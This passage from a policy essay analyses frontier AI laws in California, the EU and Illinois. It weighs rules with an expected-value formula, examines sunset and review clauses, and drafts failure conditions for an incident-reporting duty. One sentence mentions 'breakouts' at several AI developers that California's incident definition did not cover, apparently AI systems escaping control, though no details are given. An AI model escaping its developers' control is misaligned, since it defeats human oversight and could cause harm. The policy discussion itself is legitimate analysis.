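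Real cases may be closer. In the earlier illustration, a working rule halved each of twelve developers' yearly risk of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, which averts 0.06 catastrophes a year. If each catastrophe does $1 billion of damage, about the least that meets California's definition on damage alone, *B* is $60 million a year. At a confidence of 0.30, the rule would be worth up to $18 million a year, or $1.5 million per developer. If the true risk is ten times lower, the limit falls to $150,000 per developer, and a single compliance lawyer might cost more than that. For all but the lightest duties, the decision could therefore depend on the unknown value of *B*. This uncertainty matters more because nobody has measured *C* well either.

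Some critics worry about the opposite case, in which *B* is so large that the formula approves any rule. If *B* is a million and *C* is 1, a one-in-a-million chance of working is enough. Part of the answer is that *D* also grows with the stakes, so enormous stakes make compliance costs unimportant but don't justify a weak rule that blocks a stronger one. Suppose a better rule has a 0.60 chance of averting the same catastrophe, and the existing rule lowers the better rule's chance of passing by 60 percentage points. Ignoring the better rule's own costs, *D* is then 0.36*B*, and an existing rule with a 0.30 chance of working fails however large *B* is.

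This answer doesn't help when there is no better rule to block. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about invented probabilities is then fair, because no evidence could distinguish a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance. A legislature could refuse to act on any *p* that it can't defend with evidence, before it considers *B*. In theory this gives up real benefits, as someone who takes expected values seriously at every scale will object, but without such a limit, whoever describes the worst disaster could talk the legislature into almost any rule.

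A rule can also do harm. If *q* is the probability that it does and *H* is the amount, the condition becomes

*pB* − *qH* > *C* + *D*

The legislator who allowed for this gave the rule a 0.30 chance of helping and a 0.10 chance of doing harm. If *H* is also 20, the expected benefit is 6 − 2 = 4, which exceeds a cost of 1. After she sees a developer delay a release, her probabilities rise to 0.60 and 0.20, and the expected benefit doubles to 8. If *H* is 60, however, the expected benefit is 6 − 6 = 0 before the delay and 12 − 12 = 0 after it. Seeing the delay doesn't make the rule worth its cost in that case, because it raises both probabilities in the same proportion.

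### What waiting is worth

A legislature can also postpone the decision. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this kind of choice in 1974, using the example of land that an owner could preserve or develop. Development is irreversible, but if she preserves the land, she can still develop it later. If she expects to learn more about what the land is worth, preserving it has an extra value, called *option value*, because she can use what she learns.

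Adopting a frontier AI rule and going without one can both have effects that are hard to reverse. If someone steals a model's weights and publishes them, nobody can recall them, so a rule that prevents the theft keeps later choices open. But a rule that legislators can't easily repeal also closes off choices. Gersen (2007) argues in *Temporary Legislation* that blocking a repeal is almost certainly easier than passing a new law. In the first US Congress, Elbridge Gerry warned that the president or a single chamber could block the repeal of a law that had no end date. Ziosi and her co-authors expect California's early choices in carrying out SB 53 to shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

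To see how these considerations trade off, suppose the earlier numbers apply, with *B*, *C* and *D* accruing evenly over ten years and *p* at 0.30, and that everyone will know after two years whether the rule works. A legislature could adopt the rule permanently, adopt it for two years and then keep it only if it works, or wait two years while another state tries it.

| Expected value over ten years | Permanent rule | Two-year rule, then review | Wait and learn from another state |
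|---|---|---|---|
| No better rule in prospect (*D* = 0) | 5.0 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| A better rule displaced (*D* = 9) | −4.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

When *D* is 9, the permanent rule has an expected net loss, but the two-year rule has an expected net gain. The two-year rule averts an expected 1.2 of harm during the trial and costs 2, a loss of 0.8, but the trial has a 30% chance of finding a rule worth 8 over the remaining eight years. Waiting is better still because another state bears the cost of the trial. When *D* is 0, the rule's expected benefit covers its cost even while its effect is in doubt, and waiting is the worst choice.

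The figures for waiting leave out harm that continues after the wait ends. If stolen weights kept causing damage for years, a two-year delay could lead to far more harm than two years of ordinary losses. In the second row, adding 0.8 to the expected loss from waiting would make the two-year rule as good as waiting.

A legislature that waits also learns nothing about a rule's effect unless someone else adopts the rule. Even then, two years may be enough to show only whether officials issue warnings and developers act on them. A short trial is therefore more useful for judging a duty's early steps than its final outcome.

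Finally, the two-year rule is valuable only if the legislature drops it when it doesn't work. If useless rules always survive the review, the two-year rule is in effect permanent and has the same expected value as the permanent rule, −4.0. In this example, a useless rule has to lapse at least 71% of the time for the trial to be worth starting.

### Scaling the evidence to the rule

The moderate form of the outcome standard requires stronger evidence for more burdensome rules, and the formula partly supports this. A light duty to publish documents is justified even if it has only a small chance of working, and a credible account of its mechanism can show that it has that chance. The table gives illustrative thresholds for four duties.

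| Duty | *B* | *C* | *D* | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Publish a framework, where this blocks a stricter law | 20 | 1 | 9 | 0.50 |
| Obey emergency shutdown orders | 20 | 12 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Obey emergency shutdown orders, where the danger is greater | 60 | 12 | 0 | 0.20 |

A legislator who starts with a probability of 0.30 would accept the unrivalled framework duty and the shutdown power against the greater danger. Before accepting the other two, she would need evidence such as a developer delaying a release because of a test result, which would raise her probability to 0.72.

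The evidence required for a rule should scale with its burden, including whatever it displaces, relative to the harm it could avert. Considering only the direct burden would get two of these cases wrong. The framework duty that blocks a stricter law has the same direct burden as the one that doesn't, but it needs ten times the confidence. The two shutdown powers are equally burdensome, but one needs only a third of the confidence because it could prevent more harm. Process rules will usually need less evidence, but a federal disclosure law that barred every state from going further might need as much as a ban.

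### Whether expiry dates work

A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, whereas a *review clause* only requires someone to examine it. Gersen argues that temporary laws suit newly recognised risks, where a legislature's first judgement is likely to be wrong. Legislators decide again with more information, after any panic that produced the law has had time to fade. If the first judgement is likely to be right, a permanent law is better. The measures Newsom wants passed within 30 days, after a year of alarming incidents, look like good candidates for a sunset clause.

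The first American state sunset law dates from 1976, and about half the states eventually passed one, mostly to control regulatory agencies. According to *Sunset Legislation in the States*, agencies and laws typically come up for renewal every four to twelve years. Legislative staff or state auditors usually review them first and recommend expiry, continuation or continuation with changes.

Gersen reports that these sunset laws quickly fell out of favour because reviews took a lot of work and seemed to achieve little. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi wrote that states had abolished only trivial regulations, which they would probably have repealed anyway. This was an informed judgement, not a measurement. If he was right, sunset clauses mostly added paperwork instead of reducing regulation as intended.

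Congress has renewed some temporary laws and let others expire. In March 2006, it renewed most provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act, its response to the September 2001 attacks. It let a ban on certain assault weapons lapse after ten years, despite proposals to make it permanent. It renewed the law on independent counsels several times before letting it expire. None of these decisions shows by itself whether the law worked.

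Expiry dates in tax law can have little to do with evaluation. *Lasting Legislation* counts more than a hundred American tax provisions with expiry dates at the start of this century, up from fewer than two dozen a decade earlier. It attributes their popularity partly to budget rules that make a temporary tax cut look cheaper than a permanent one. At the end of 2010 Congress renewed some of the most important provisions, including lower rates on dividends and capital gains.

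The best evidence against the belief that legislators always renew temporary laws comes from Israel. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, found that most of the temporary laws he studied in the Israeli parliament had expired. Temporary laws had grown from 3.49% of legislation in the first parliament to 15.41% in the nineteenth, but he found little support for the idea that legislators used them to experiment and learn. Some may have expired because they were no longer needed, so their expiry does not show that parliament dropped the laws that failed.

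In a more recent study of American states, *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Jones and Quandt (2025) found the most consistent gains where sunset clauses applied to whole agencies, though the gains varied from state to state. Clauses for individual rules helped only when legislators examined the rules seriously and a rule actually lapsed if nobody acted; otherwise, the expiry dates became symbolic.

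Nobody in this literature reports how often *useless* rules lapse, and a legislature would need that figure to compare with the 71% in the example. The record suggests that an expiry date is unlikely to be enough if legislators can renew a rule without looking at evidence. A useful rule can also expire through inattention or deadlock, and opponents who could never win a repeal would only need to stall. The usual interval of four to twelve years is very long for a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

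### Review in California, the European Union and Illinois

None of the three rules sets an expiry date for developers' duties. SB 53 does, however, automatically dissolve the consortium assigned to plan a public computing cluster once the consortium delivers its report.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date for developers' duties | None | None | None |
| Who reviews the rule | Department of Technology | European Commission | Emergency management agency, with the attorney general |
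| First review due | January 2027, then yearly | August 2029, then every four years, as adopted in 2024 | January 2029, then yearly |
| What it covers | Three definitions of which models and developers the law covers | The whole Act | Any part of the law |

California's review comes first but covers the least. The National Law Review advises businesses that the three definitions will probably expand. The attorney general will publish a yearly summary of whistleblower reports alongside the summary of incidents. No official has to use the three documents together to assess whether the duties are working.

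Illinois officials may recommend changes to any part of SB 315, including repeal, but they need not test whether a duty has had an effect. The framework and audit duties begin only in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so the first report will cover only one year of them.

The auditors could help to identify implementation failures. An engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires them to describe where a developer departed from the law's requirements, assess its internal controls and check whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework.

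The EU's general review has the widest scope but comes four years after the duties for general-purpose models began. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the changes that European legislators adopted in July 2026, before that review, to simplify how the Act takes effect. The Commission can also extend the systemic-risk duties to more models without a new law, by weighing criteria such as their measured capabilities and number of business users.

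The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that a separate "fitness check" will examine the cumulative impact of all EU digital law. A study of the combined effect of dozens of laws is better suited to finding excessive burdens than to showing whether one safety duty reduces risk.

### Failure conditions for an incident-reporting duty

A *failure condition* is a result that legislators agree in advance to treat as evidence that a rule is not working. It is the counterpart of the if-then commitment, which sets when a safeguard should begin. If supporters and opponents agree on the conditions before they see the data, neither side can later explain away an inconvenient result.

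The table gives draft review conditions for a duty like the one in SB 53, and these would apply after two years. The percentages are illustrative, and a legislature would have to choose its own.

| Condition | The duty fails if | Evidence needed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The legal definition covers fewer than half of the first five serious incidents | An independent list, compiled from victims, journalists and researchers | Widen the definition |
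| Reporting | Developers report fewer than four in five covered incidents on time | The independent list and developers' logs | Enforce the duty, then raise penalties |
| Warning | Officials alert other developers to fewer than half of the shared weaknesses they learn about | The agency's records | Hire experts or move the task elsewhere |
| Response | Fewer than half of the developers that receive an alert check their systems within 30 days | Inspection of developers' logs | Require a reply to every alert |
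| Concealment | Developers record fewer anomalies per hour of testing, and outsiders discover a growing share of incidents | Logs from before and after the duty began | Limit the use of reports in lawsuits; repeal if this continues |
| Repair | Developers take as long to fix the causes of incidents as they did before | Dates of discovery and repair | Let the duty lapse |

Only the last two conditions point towards repeal. A duty that fails on coverage may be sound but badly defined. One that fails on warning might still work through deadline pressure, in which case it should pass on repair.

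Conditions like these need far less data than a study of catastrophes. Suppose a good definition covers 80% of serious incidents and a bad one covers 20%. With five independent incidents, the coverage condition would wrongly fail the good definition about 6% of the time and wrongly pass the bad one equally often. The condition would be less reliable if the incidents shared a cause.

California's duty would already fail this condition. On officials' reading of SB 53, the definition did not cover the breakouts at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. If each counts as one incident, the definition could cover at most two of the first five. Had the law included this condition, legislators would now be discussing how to widen the definition, without having to argue over whether one dramatic attack discredits the whole statute.

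If fewer than five serious incidents occur in two years, the coverage condition has not been tested, and supporters should not count it as passed. The legislature could extend the test once, but repeated extensions would amount to routine renewal.

Developers will try to do well on whatever the conditions measure. They might reply to every alert with a form letter, or record trivial anomalies to keep their totals high. Officials face a similar temptation because they don't want to run a programme that fails, so someone else should draft the conditions and judge the results. The conditions will also become outdated as models change, so legislators should be able to revise them, but only for the next period and with a public list of every change. Many developers have not followed these practices when revising their own frameworks.

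The consequences of the review should also be fixed in advance. A legislature could let the duty continue if it passes and expire if it fails on concealment or repair, unless legislators vote to save it. Legislative inaction would then neither end a useful duty nor preserve a useless one. This gives considerable power to whoever declares the result, but without a fixed consequence the reviewer may put off the decision for years, as the FDA did with some cancer drugs.

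All of this depends on data that the laws do not yet require. Under SB 53, developers must keep the unredacted text of published documents for five years, but an evaluator would also need records of near misses, testing hours and repair dates. Collecting these adds to *C*, so the list of required records should stay short. Illinois already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of administering its law, and legislators could extend that fee to pay for an independent evaluator.

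Records from before a duty begins are the hardest to replace. For incident reporting, California would now have to rely on whatever logs developers kept before 2026. Officials in Illinois still have a year to record how, without audits, developers test their models and how often they delay releases.
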